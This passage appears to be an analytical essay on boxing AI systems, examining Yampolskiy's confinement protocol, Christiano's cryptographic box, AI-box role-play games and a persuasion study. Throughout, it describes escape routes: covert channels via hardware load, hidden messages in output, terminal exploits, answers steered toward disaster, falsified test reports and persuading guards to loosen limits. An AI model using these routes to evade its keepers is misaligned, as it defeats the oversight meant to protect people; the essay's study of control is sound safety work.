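*System resource attacks* use the computer itself. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* describes a confined AI that manipulates hardware components to open a covert channel on a physically isolated machine. This class also builds on earlier work, since it extends Lampson's example of the load, and security researchers have long studied what a computer reveals through heat, sound and radio emissions. The article that Hot Air reposted offers a partial defence, a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. A program inside it has limited access to the real hardware and cannot control the fan directly. But hard work heats the processor, which makes the fan speed up, so the program may still affect the fan by varying its workload.

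An AI may be able to escape through an ordinary bug in the software around it, without anything so elaborate. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for building containers for intelligent programs, meant to protect against information leakage, social engineering and cyberattacks from within the container. Programmers regularly find exploitable bugs in isolation software, so this route deserves more attention than the exotic ones that follow.

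*Beyond current physics* covers an AI that discovers unknown laws of nature and uses them to send messages or escape. Nobody can rule this out, since physicists know that their theories are incomplete. But in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the University of Colorado physicist Matthew Fox (not Joshua Fox, who wrote with Yampolskiy) argued that an intelligent machine is a physical device and so cannot transcend the laws of physics, whatever these turn out to be. He added that it almost certainly cannot compute anything that an ordinary computer could not in principle compute, though it might be far faster.

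These limits are too loose to help an engineer, who has to build the box with today's physics, but this class of escape has little bearing on decisions anyway. Undiscovered physics that could defeat a box could presumably defeat any other physical safeguard, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. An escape through a known effect that the designers overlooked is much more likely, and that belongs with the system resource attacks.

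*Pseudoscientific attacks* involve powers such as telepathy, psychokinesis (moving things by thought) and precognition (knowledge of the future). Nothing in security practice supports this class, and it later attracted ridicule. If Matthew Fox is right, it also isn't a separate class. He cited Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, who argued that any event that affects physical things would count as a newly discovered physical event. A machine that could move objects by thought would therefore be using unknown physics, which Yampolskiy had already covered.

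He may have included it for completeness, since Lampson's approach depends on a full list of channels. But Lampson's examples all came from how real computer systems work. A list that puts telepathy beside bribery doesn't help a designer decide where to spend money, and it makes the well-founded items easier to dismiss. The countermeasures part of the chapter in *Artificial Superintelligence* has no heading for pseudoscientific attacks. One heading combines system resource attacks with "future threat", and the others cover social engineering, external causes and in-leaking.

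*External causes* are events that open the box from outside. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* names wars, terrorist acts and robot rights activists. The activists have a precedent in people who have broken into laboratories to free animals. This class is one of the best understood because guards, backup sites and background checks on staff are standard defences. But it does not fit the definition, which says an AI escapes when *it* succeeds in violating the protocol. If a bomb or a burglar sets an AI loose, the AI has not violated the protocol itself. If the AI had encouraged the burglar, the case would belong under social engineering.

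*Information in-leaking* is the flow of information into the confined system, whereas Lampson worried about information getting out. Chalmers had warned that an AI++ could use human texts to model its observers. In-leaking makes the other ways out easier, above all social engineering, because a manipulator needs to know something about the victim, though it is not strictly a way out itself. The definition covers it, since an exchange of information can run in either direction, but only when the information is *unauthorised*. Authorised information can be just as useful to the machine. For example, a researcher who asks it to compare two cancer drugs reveals that its keepers have bodies, fall ill and want something it can provide.

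### An authorised answer that does harm

Suppose the keepers ask for a cheap way to purify water. The AI describes a process, the reviewers approve it, and the answer leaves through the proper channel. Ten years later, the process turns out to have poisoned a large part of the population. Under the 2012 definition, the AI has not escaped, even if it foresaw and intended the result, because no information passed without permission and nobody broke the protocol.

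The same holds if the answer eventually sets the machine free. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) deals with this case by defining escape differently. It describes an oracle that receives the greatest possible reward for getting out, and assumes that at least one of its available outputs would eventually lead to its release, perhaps through blackmail, bribery, or answers that subtly change the world. The oracle can therefore escape by giving a permitted output, without breaking any rule.

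Each definition has a serious drawback. Under the definition by protocol, the keepers can check whether the machine complied, at least on the channels they know about, but compliance does not show that the answers were harmless. The definition by consequences includes a harmful answer if it leads to release, but nobody can apply it in time, because that would require predicting everything that follows from an answer by a machine more intelligent than the reader. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* therefore assumes an arbitrarily intelligent oracle and looks for arrangements that would be safe without anyone having to sort safe outputs from dangerous ones by inspection.

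Some harms fall outside both definitions. Armstrong and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Security Solutions for Intelligent and Complex Systems*, a chapter that combines the 2012 article with two papers on oracles, warned that people might become dependent on a confined oracle. The oracle would then remain confined and follow every rule while its keepers lost the ability to manage without it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) lists tampering with the test environment among the things an AI might have an incentive to do. Such tampering need not send out any forbidden information, since it could falsify the test report that researchers asked for and receive through an approved channel.

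There are good reasons to keep the definition narrow. Confinement is one safety measure among several, and counting every bad result as an escape would make the confinement problem the whole problem of AI safety. If harm follows from a message that the AI's guards read and chose to release, the confinement itself has not failed. A narrow definition also gives security researchers, whom Yampolskiy wanted to recruit, a protocol with stated rules to work on.

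The defence works only if nobody takes "it has not escaped" to mean "it is safe". In the later chapter, Armstrong and Yampolskiy asked the better question of whether confinement could reduce the risk enough to make running an AI in a box permissible when running it unconfined would not be. That depends on which answers the confinement authority lets out, and the definition does not specify which ones it should. Yampolskiy tried to provide this guidance in his protocol by restricting the questions people may ask.

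## The proposed protocol and whether it is secure

Yampolskiy's protocol lets people ask a confined AI only *safe questions* with restricted answers. A safe question is one that a human could answer without help from a superintelligence. In practice, a restricted answer is a choice from a short list, such as A or B. Yampolskiy excluded open-ended questions because they carry dangers, including social engineering by the AI. A group of experts could review each question before anyone asks it.

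The rest of the protocol covers the machine and its guards. Only unintelligent programs that have no option to release the AI supervise, maintain and interact with it. The AI's makers obfuscate its source code and hardware configuration so that it cannot easily work out how it is built. They supply the important modules only in *homomorphically encrypted* form, which lets a computer work on data it cannot read. The protocol also includes the hazard symbol, which warns people about the machine but does not help confine the AI.

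Yampolskiy believed this communication protocol to be "verifiably secure against information leaking", even if the AI had a full description of it. Security engineers usually require a system to stay secure even when an attacker knows how it works, since the attacker will probably find out. He also thought that a correct implementation would in effect give humanity a superintelligent oracle. In the paper's abstract, he promised only a "more secure" environment.

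### Two possible cures

His example is a scientist who has two possible cures for cancer and asks the AI which to try first. Without the AI, each would take about three years of hard work to develop and test, and she thinks they are equally likely to work. If she starts with the wrong one, humanity still gets a cure, but three years later. The example therefore assumes that exactly one of the two works and that she cannot test both at once.

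Yampolskiy considered this question safe because each answer is equally likely to be correct, a human could answer it unaided, and the answer fits into a single bit, which makes it hard to hide a message there. He compared the AI to a very lucky guesser on a multiple-choice test.

If the scientist tosses a coin, she waits three years half the time and six years the other half, so her expected wait is 4.5 years. A truthful AI cuts the wait to three years, while a hostile AI that knows the right answer will give the wrong one and make her wait six. The delay caused by a hostile AI grows with the number of candidates. If one of *n* works and each takes three years, the expected wait is 3(*n* + 1)/2 years when she tries them in random order and 3*n* years with a hostile AI.

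| How the scientist chooses | Two candidates | Twenty candidates |
|---|---|---|
| By chance | 4.5 years | 31.5 years |
| On the advice of a truthful AI | 3 years | 3 years |
| On the advice of a hostile AI | 6 years | 60 years |

Yampolskiy wrote that the AI's help would "only speed up progress but in no way change the outcome." That holds only for a truthful AI. If the scientist thinks the AI is truthful with probability *t*, her expected wait for two candidates is 6 − 3*t* years, which beats the coin only when *t* is above one half. So she still has to trust the machine a little, and if she distrusts it she should toss the coin. (Doing the opposite of what it recommends is no way out, because a clever enough liar would expect that.)

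The delay also matters more than the phrase "in no way change the outcome" suggests. Suppose the disease kills a million people a year. A hostile answer then leads to one and a half million more deaths, on average, than choosing by coin flip would. That loss is still limited compared with what people feared from superintelligence, and the example does succeed in limiting it. But the gain is also limited, because a laboratory that could pay for a second team would test both candidates at once and have the cure in three years without any AI. The machine's answer is therefore worth about as much as the second team.

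The example is less reassuring if the candidates differ in more than whether they work. Suppose both cure the cancer, but one causes heart failure fifteen years later, after the trials have ended. The two look equal to the scientist, but the AI may know which one is harmful, and its single bit then determines whether the patients die of heart failure.

### What makes a question safe

The definition of a safe question is much looser than the example. Anyone could answer "Should we connect you to the internet, yes or no?" without help, and the answer fits into one bit, but no sensible keeper would leave that decision to the AI. The experts who review the questions therefore have to apply a stricter standard than the definition.

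The equal odds in the cancer example suggest a test: a question passes if the keepers would be content to let a coin decide it. The scientist would accept a coin's choice between her two cures, but nobody would let a coin decide about the internet connection. Reviewers examine the question and their own plans before the AI replies, which gives the test an advantage over any scheme in which people must judge whether a superintelligent machine's advice is honest. However, the test depends on what the reviewers know, and they would have approved the question about the drug that damages hearts.

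The protocol's definition of a safe question also leaves out how long a human would need to answer and how likely the answer is to be right. Yampolskiy's earlier paper, *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, counts a problem as an "AI problem" only if it can be solved by a *Human Oracle*, an imaginary function that can compute anything that any human mind can compute. This is close to the protocol's requirement that a human could answer a safe question. But the paper also describes more exact definitions by Shahaf and Amir, which record how long a person needs for a problem and how often the person gets it right. The scientist is right half the time if she answers today, and she can be certain only after a three-year test. The protocol's definition treats these as the same case, although the AI's answer is valuable only because of the difference between them.

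In the same paper, Yampolskiy noted that "Write a program to pass Turing Test" is not known to be within human ability, so it does not count as an AI problem and the protocol rules it out. By that standard, a request for the design of a Friendly AI is not a safe question either, and it is also far too open-ended. Yet some people wanted a boxed superintelligence for exactly that purpose.

Many searches consist of slow tests in which a failure wastes little except time. Engineers choose which of several alloys to test for metal fatigue, and mathematicians choose which of two approaches to a proof to spend a year on. An oracle that only ranked such options correctly would be very useful, so a reader on the forum LessWrong went too far in 2012 in doubting that anyone could construct safe questions "for a non-trivial case." The reader was right, however, that the class of safe questions is narrow.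 People have to draw up the candidates, and if the AI identifies a third cure that is better than the two listed, it has no way to report it.

Restricted answers do help with another problem, the wording of questions. In the forum thread *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, a commenter argued that nobody can safely question a powerful oracle without first verifying how it interprets grammar. An oracle that misreads an open request might do something nobody wanted. If it misreads the question about the cures, it still has to reply A or B, and at worst the scientist starts with the wrong cure.

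### What twenty answers can do

Yampolskiy argued that one answer from an oracle would be safe, but an oracle in use will give many. A simple calculation, not taken from his article, shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows.

If a laboratory asks an AI *k* questions, each with two possible answers, and acts on every reply, the AI is choosing among 2^*k* courses of action. Twenty questions give 1,048,576. Each answer satisfies the definition of safety, because people could have taken any of these courses without the AI. But if just one course leads to disaster, a laboratory that chose its answers by tossing coins would have about a one-in-a-million chance of taking it, while a hostile AI that can foresee the results would choose it every time.

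The calculation also gives the protocol something it deserves, which is a limit on the harm. Let *q* be the probability of disaster if coins decide all *k* answers, and let *r*(*s*) be the probability of disaster after a particular sequence of answers *s*. Since coins make every sequence equally likely, *q* is the average of *r*(*s*) over all 2^*k* sequences. No single term in an average of 2^*k* non-negative numbers can be more than 2^*k* times the average, so

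r(s) ≤ 2^k · q

for every *s*, including the one that a hostile AI would choose. One answer can at most double the risk. That agrees with the cancer example, where the hostile AI raises the chance of a six-year wait from a half to one.

A laboratory could use this limit to decide how many questions to ask. Suppose it believes that coin flips would lead to disaster one time in a billion, and it will accept a risk of one in a thousand. It can then ask nineteen questions, which multiply the risk by up to 524,288, but a twentieth could raise the risk slightly above one in a thousand. If the risk with coin flips is one in a million, twenty questions leave no guarantee. Anyone can verify the number of questions, but nobody knows how to measure *q*, the risk with coin flips, for a programme of research, so "verifiably" is the wrong word for the protocol's protection against harm.

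The limit also depends on the AI controlling nothing except the choice between A and B. If it can also refuse to answer, it has three options each time, and twenty questions allow about 3.5 billion different sequences of responses. If it can reply at any second within an hour, there are 7,200 distinguishable replies to a single question, so each reply can carry nearly thirteen bits. A careful supervisor program would release every answer at a fixed time and replace any refusal with A or B chosen at random.

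Wiping the machine's memory between questions might make it harder for the AI to steer a long series of them. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* lists periodic resets among the measures from the Louisville and Oxford papers. Each fresh copy would see one question and have to guess the earlier copies' answers. But it could often infer them from the question itself. If asked to choose between two doses of drug A, for example, it could tell that somebody had already picked drug A.

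The protocol does much better against leaks in the ordinary sense. Twenty bits are enough for about four letters of the alphabet, so the AI cannot smuggle out a copy of itself or a set of instructions in its answers. The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* summarise the protocol as asking "a small number of multiple-choice questions" and call this the strictest possible policy, because a few bits leave no room for hidden messages or tricks. The limit does rule out hidden messages, but it doesn't rule out every trick, because the AI can choose the worst permitted answer without using any extra bits.

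### Code that the AI can run but not read

Yampolskiy intended the encrypted modules, unlike the restricted answers, to keep the AI from analysing its own workings while still letting it use the modules for computation, or even to improve itself.

A toy cipher shows how someone can compute with numbers without reading them. To encrypt a number, cube it and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. A worker who has seen only these results multiplies 8 by 31, divides by 33 again and is left with 17. The owner decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 8, the product of 2 and 4. The worker has multiplied the two numbers without learning either of them or the answer. (Anybody can break a cipher this small; real ones use enormous numbers.)

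This cipher works only for multiplication, while a *fully homomorphic* scheme also works for addition. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier explained in *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* that these two operations are enough to express any computation, so a fully homomorphic scheme lets an untrusted party run any calculation on data it cannot read. Craig Gentry published the first such scheme in 2009.

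It is hard to see how this would work for separate modules inside an AI. An encrypted module's output is also encrypted, so the rest of the AI cannot use it unless something in the box decrypts it. That component needs the secret key, which the AI could then look for. Hiding a program's workings while letting it give readable results is a separate task called program obfuscation, and cryptographers had already proved that no general method can do it perfectly.

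A LessWrong reader asked why Yampolskiy wanted to encrypt only the important modules instead of the whole program. The reader thought the other measures would add little if homomorphic encryption worked and somebody had proved it correct. Yampolskiy could reply that encrypting the whole program would slow it down too much. Schneier called Gentry's homomorphic encryption scheme "completely impractical". *Decentralized FHE Computer*, a cryptography paper from 2024, reports that such encryption is becoming more practical but still lists high computational requirements as a critical challenge. A laboratory might tolerate the slowdown for a few modules but not for a whole AI.

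The reader's alternative already existed as a proposal. In 2010 Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI alignment researcher, had described a cryptographic box for getting a friendly AI out of an unfriendly one, which he called Hal. It works as follows:

1. The keepers encrypt Hal and run it in encrypted form, far away from the secret key. They can give it as much information about the world as it wants.
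2. Hal writes the code of a new AI as its output, which is encrypted too.
3. The keepers destroy Hal.
4. They run a test for friendliness on the encrypted code and decrypt one bit, which tells them whether it passed.
5. If it failed, they do nothing more. If it passed, they run the new AI in encrypted form and decrypt only its output.

Christiano argued for the security of the box by contradiction. If Hal, while encrypted, could affect the outside world in a way that a feasible computation could detect, an observer could distinguish an encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program by looking for the effect. But a secure cipher prevents anyone from distinguishing two encrypted messages by a feasible computation, so Hal can have no such effect unless someone can break the cipher. This covers signals sent through the fan or the load on the processor, which restricting the AI's answers does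 not stop. Christiano still saw a danger in the secret key, because the computations that use it give off radiation from which a powerful enough AI might recover the key. He suggested doing those computations on a quantum computer or, for the "fantastically paranoid", shredding the key.

The weak point is the friendliness test, which nobody knew how to write. Christiano admitted that assuming such a test was optimistic, though he thought certifying a friendly AI would be significantly easier than finding one. Hal has a strong incentive to find a program that passes the test without being friendly. An error would be very dangerous because a single false pass lets a new AI send out any message, whereas Yampolskiy's protocol never lets that much out at once.

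Each proposal blocks a way for the AI to affect the world that the other leaves open, so the other measures are still needed even with full encryption. Encryption stops the AI from affecting the world through side effects, but somebody still decrypts the answer and acts on it. Encryption would not alter harmful advice, such as a recommendation to start with the drug that damages hearts.

Christiano also suggested better questions to ask, those with one correct answer that a program can check. The keepers should look at the answer only after it has passed the check. In a related essay, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, he imagined a genie, far more intelligent than all human scientists together, that wants to destroy civilisation and can speak only through a filter its owner designed. Suppose the owner asks for the smaller prime factor of a 600-digit number that is the product of two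 primes of similar size. The answer is about 1,000 bits long, far more than Yampolskiy's single bit. But if the filter checks the answer by multiplication and blocks anything wrong, the genie can only give the right factor or nothing.

The length of an answer is a poor measure of its danger. A better measure is the number of different answers the filter would let through. By that measure the factoring question and the question about the cures are equal, with two possible results each, but the keepers can check the factor instantly and the cure only after three years. Yampolskiy's definition excludes some of the safest questions, including the factoring question, because no human could find such a factor unaided in a reasonable time.

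Nobody appears to have built a working box of this kind for a powerful AI. One enthusiast began learning mathematics and programming for this purpose in September 2023 and four months later was *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*.

### Proving that an AI exists without showing it

Yampolskiy also relied on obfuscation and encryption in another paper of the same period, but to keep people away from the AI. *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Yampolskiy, 2012) describes a lone inventor who has built a truly intelligent system and fears that security agencies, corporations or foreign governments will try to steal it. The inventor hides the system and wants to prove that it exists without revealing its design.

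The solution borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, which convince somebody that a claim is true without revealing anything about how to prove it, and from CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs. Yampolskiy's "SuperCAPTCHA" consists of so many tasks requiring human-level intelligence that all of humanity could not finish them in time. If the tasks need 50 billion hours of human work and the inventor returns them completed after one hour, people cannot have done the work, because the world's seven billion people could do only seven billion hours of it in that time. In another version, the system describes 100 billion random images in, say, two minutes, and human graders check a random sample of the descriptions.

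The protocol would give a hostile AI a very good way to send hidden messages. If the AI hid a message in 100 of the 100 billion descriptions, graders who checked a thousand at random would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing any of the 100. Checking a sample can therefore show that a system is capable without showing that its output is harmless.

Yampolskiy even suggested that the inventor could let the system design the tests. The suggestion makes sense in a paper that treats outsiders as the danger and the AI as a valuable possession. But an inventor who also accepted the confinement article would have to choose between proving the achievement and limiting the machine's communication to a few bits.

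### The guards and their rules

A LessWrong reader mocked the protocol's reliance on unintelligent supervisors, commenting "as if an unintelligent program is not gameable." Simple programs do have exploitable faults. The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* list several in terminal programs, the text windows programmers use. In xterm, text sent to the screen could change the window's title and then make the terminal type that title as a command. An AI that could print any text might have used this to take over the computer of anyone who viewed its output.

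Yampolskiy could reply that restricting the AI's answers protects the supervisor. A program that displays any text at all is complicated, but one that passes on a single bit can be short enough for people to check line by line, and nobody can bribe or frighten it. This reply works well for messages but less well for maintenance, since a program can restart a crashed process but somebody has to replace a broken disk. The people who wrote the supervisor can also rewrite it, so the AI's release still depends on them even if the program has no option to grant it.

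The LessWrong reader who doubted that safe questions exist also asked what would stop a determined superintelligence from getting people to relax the constraints "bit by bit." This is the forum's most serious objection, because it applies even if every part of the protocol works. Suppose the AI correctly answers ten questions like the one about the cures. Random guessing would achieve this about once in 1,024 attempts, so the keepers have strong evidence that the AI is competent. But they have little evidence that it is friendly, since a hostile AI that hoped for more freedom would also tell the truth while the stakes were low.

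Patients are dying in the meantime, and the AI may have a better cure than any on the list, so somebody will suggest letting it explain itself in a single paragraph. Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a hundred words carry some 500 bits. Allowing the paragraph therefore raises the limit on harm by a factor of 2^500, which makes the limit worthless.

Yampolskiy could recommend that the keepers fix the number and form of the questions in advance and shut the machine down after the last one. He could add that the rules need not last forever, because he meant confinement only to buy time. A fixed limit would stop the gradual loosening of the rules if nobody could raise it. But whoever sets the limit can usually raise it, and the AI would give them a strong reason to do so by answering ten questions correctly, even if it could say only A or B.

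## The AI-box games as evidence for and against confinement

In 2011, almost the only evidence on whether keepers would stick to a fixed limit came from a role-playing game. In an AI-box game, two people talk over text chat. One plays an AI in a box, and the other plays a gatekeeper who can release it. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to let the AI out, and the gatekeeper wins by holding out for an agreed time, usually at least two hours.

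Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He had promised to pay them $10 and $20 if they kept him in, and both let him out. People later offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He played three more games, won the first, lost the other two and stopped, saying that he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

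Justin Corwin, another enthusiast, played 26 games. According to the LessWrong Wiki, he set no time limit and approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. The wiki gives no count of Corwin's wins, only the statement that he and Yudkowsky got out of the box on "many - but not all" occasions.

### The rules

Yudkowsky wrote his full rules after the second game. The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum, although Yudkowsky said he had voluntarily followed what later became the rules for the AI player. His policy at the time was to play only against people who advocated boxing a superhuman AI and said they could not imagine how it would persuade them.

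Several rules make the AI player's task harder. The AI player can't offer the gatekeeper real money or favours. It does not count as a release if the AI player tricks the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" or gets the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a nanotechnology device, even though a real AI could use such a device to escape. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, may drop out of character, and has the last word in any dispute about the rules.

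Other rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full time, may not destroy the AI before then, and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one, and both players treat it as real. The AI player also decides the results of any test of the cure and what an inspection of the AI's source code reveals. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, so the AI player has to persuade only one person.

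The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more. Yudkowsky wanted this rule to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and claiming that they would never have been persuaded. According to LessWrong, the text of his games is still not public.

### Yampolskiy's two readings

In the 2011 survey, Yampolskiy wrote that Yudkowsky "did the most to discredit" the AI box. He reported the three releases in five games and said they had "demonstrated that even human level intelligence is sufficient to escape". In the 2012 article, he wrote that careful analysis of the rules showed the games to be "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement".

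A LessWrong reader quoted that sentence, replied "Well, weren't they?" and added that this had been the whole point. That is a fair answer to the complaint about design, because people who stage a demonstration usually know what they hope to show, but the reader conceded too much. Yudkowsky was challenging only the belief that nothing a machine typed could change the mind of a person who had resolved to refuse, not confinement in general. He wrote that if one side had no chance of winning, that would be "a legitimate answer to the question". If he had wanted to rig the game against confinement, he would hardly have excluded the blueprint, the sort of "helpful advice" that freed Vinge's prisoner, or let the gatekeeper win by typing "no" for two hours.

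"Unscientific" is accurate. Yudkowsky himself had called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that was better than none.

The dates leave it uncertain whether Yampolskiy changed his mind. He presented the survey in October 2011, and the abstract of his confinement article has a 2011 copyright line, so he may well have written the two within months of each other. They differ more clearly in purpose. In the survey he was reporting objections to a whole class of proposals, while in the article he was proposing a box of his own and had to deal with the best-known objection to it. Although he dismissed the games as evidence, he still applied their lesson in the article, listing social engineering first among the escape routes and banning open conversation in the protocol.

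### What three releases in five games can show

People have drawn three conclusions of very different strength from the games: that a skilled talker can get some gatekeepers to open the box, that he can get most of them to open it, and that no confinement can hold.

The games are good evidence that *some* gatekeepers would release the AI. If a determined gatekeeper gave in only once in a hundred games, the chance of three or more releases in five games would be about one in 100,000. Either determined gatekeepers give in more often than that, or something else explains the releases.

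That "something else" weakens the evidence, because nobody outside the games can rule it out. Forum users suggested, for example, that the AI player might have argued that a reported release would make the public take the dangers of AI seriously. A gatekeeper who accepted that argument would have released the AI to do good in the real world, and we could learn nothing from the release about how anyone would guard a real machine. Yudkowsky denied using any clever trick and said he had done it "the hard way". But if a reader gives such an explanation even a 1 per cent chance, that is a thousand times larger than the one in 100,000, and only the transcripts could reduce it.

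For *most* gatekeepers the numbers are too small. The usual 95 per cent interval for a success rate contains every rate that the result doesn't make too surprising. At the lower end is the rate *p* at which three or more wins in five would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025

At the lower end of the range, the persuader's chance of winning a game, *p*, is about 0.15. At the upper end, *p* is about 0.95, and three or fewer wins would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. The games are therefore compatible with a persuader who succeeds anywhere from about one time in seven to nearly always.

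Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes five independent games against gatekeepers drawn at random from some population. Yudkowsky's opponents were volunteers. The first two were confident advocates of boxing, while the later three struck him as only curious. He played the AI every time, so the rate reflects his skill, and he stopped after two losses in a row. A larger sample would narrow the interval but leave these problems in place. If Corwin had won 13 of his 26 games (an invented figure), the interval would run from about 30 to 70 per cent, but it would still describe only Corwin and the people he chose to approach.

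The stakes may also have mattered. The gatekeeper in the third game, who let Yudkowsky out, later observed on the forum that Yudkowsky had succeeded when little money was involved or the gatekeeper was indifferent to it, and had failed when the stakes were high. That would make the games a poor guide to a real box, where the stakes are enormous. However, even if attitudes to money made no difference, there was a one-in-ten chance that the two losses would fall on the two gatekeepers who supposedly cared about it. The evidence for the pattern is therefore weak, especially since it was noticed only after the games.

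It is also unclear whether real stakes would make a gatekeeper more or less likely to open the box. A real gatekeeper would have much more to fear from opening it, but a real AI could offer real cures. Apparently the same gatekeeper made this point, and added that he still supported boxing, as did nearly everyone he had discussed it with at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford. He thought the game provided a bit of evidence but did not show that boxing was useless. Because he had opened the box himself, his view is a useful corrective to the "general consensus" that Yampolskiy reported in 2011.

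The games have little bearing on the conclusion that no form of confinement can hold, because they tested only one arrangement, in which a single untrained guard must listen to the prisoner and has sole power to release it. If each guard gave in 60 per cent of the time, as Yudkowsky's did, and guards decided independently, a committee of three would release the prisoner about 22 per cent of the time if all three had to consent, and about 94 per cent of the time if any one of them could open the box alone. Real guards would not be independent, because an argument that works on one may work on the others. Yudkowsky listed committees among the variants worth trying but said he didn't have the time.

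Later players' reports are also anecdotal. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, and wrote a modified set of rules after finding Yudkowsky's lacking. In *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*, a player describes inventing a new strategy for the AI and losing with it. The AI player also lost in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, where the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting. One commenter there said that a gatekeeper could commit in advance to answering every offer with a polite refusal, which amounts to "being bored for two hours".

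Gatekeepers' wins prove as little as their losses. It would take 299 games without a single release to show with 95 per cent confidence that trained gatekeepers give in less than once in a hundred games. Even a 1 per cent rate would be too high for a gatekeeper who talks to the machine every day, since a hundred independent conversations at that rate give a 63 per cent chance of at least one release.

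### Measured persuasion

Readers who take the games seriously usually reason that a human has talked gatekeepers into opening the box, and that a superhuman machine would be at least as persuasive. Nobody could test the second claim in 2012, but experimenters now can, at least for existing systems.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group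 chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

To find people who could beat them, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a fundraising firm, and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

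| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in attitude beyond control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

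The last row comes from a comparison within the second experiment. Measured the same way, the debaters' gap before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching seemed to narrow it, but the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments scored above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

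The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence.

This is far better evidence than the games, and it is hard to object that a machine might lack a human player's talent for persuasion. But Hackenburg and colleagues studied people who had no reason to resist. Their participants were paid volunteers with ordinary political opinions, who lost nothing by changing an answer and at most a pound by giving to charity. A gatekeeper has decided in advance to keep the AI confined, knows that it may be hostile, and would be responsible for a disaster. A 13-point shift on an agreement scale can't be converted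 into a probability that such a person would open the box.

The experiments also trained only the persuaders. The closest to trained targets were participants who already knew a lot about the issue. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among them and 7.0 among those who knew less, which suggests that knowledge alone would not protect a guard. This result provides little evidence about training in how to refuse, which is closer to the commenter's polite refusal.

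Participants were also largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which is more worrying for a guard who has to evaluate what the machine tells him. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had made things up, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

A delay before release might help. When the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared. This fading doesn't help if the guard can open the box immediately, because the AI needs to persuade the guard only once. It could matter a great deal if a release took effect only after the guard confirmed it months later, without having talked to the AI in between.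 Yudkowsky's rules don't allow a test of this, because if a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player may announce that the week has passed and carry on.

### If the AI can answer only A or B

Yampolskiy's safe questions give the AI no opportunity to argue. It cannot describe the patients it would save, tailor an appeal to a lonely guard or threaten anyone. If the keepers follow the protocol, the AI-box games are not directly relevant to it. In that respect Yampolskiy was justified in setting the games aside, although he gave a different reason.

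The experiments offer some support for restricting the machine's output. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI that wrote about as much as the debaters and took as long to do so. Its replies shrank from 294 words to 55, its average number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. The number of claims seems to explain much of the machine's advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

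However, the restricted AI still persuaded people about as well as the coached debaters did. It was also far less restricted than Yampolskiy's oracle. It wrote about 350 words per conversation, or roughly 1,750 bits at Shannon's rough rate of one bit per letter, compared with one bit for a safe question. The trend favours Yampolskiy's position, but it comes from persuaders who all argued in their own words, so it can't be reliably extended to an oracle that makes a single choice.

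The games become relevant again if the keepers relax the protocol and let the oracle explain itself in words. Neither Yudkowsky's rules nor his list of variants covers the earlier step, in which an oracle that can still only answer A or B earns enough trust for its keepers to consider the change. That step would be easy to test. Experimenters could give a group of keepers a series of high-stakes choices and an adviser that is always right but can only pick from a list, then let them vote on whether it may explain itself.

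## How the proposal was received, 2012 to 2014

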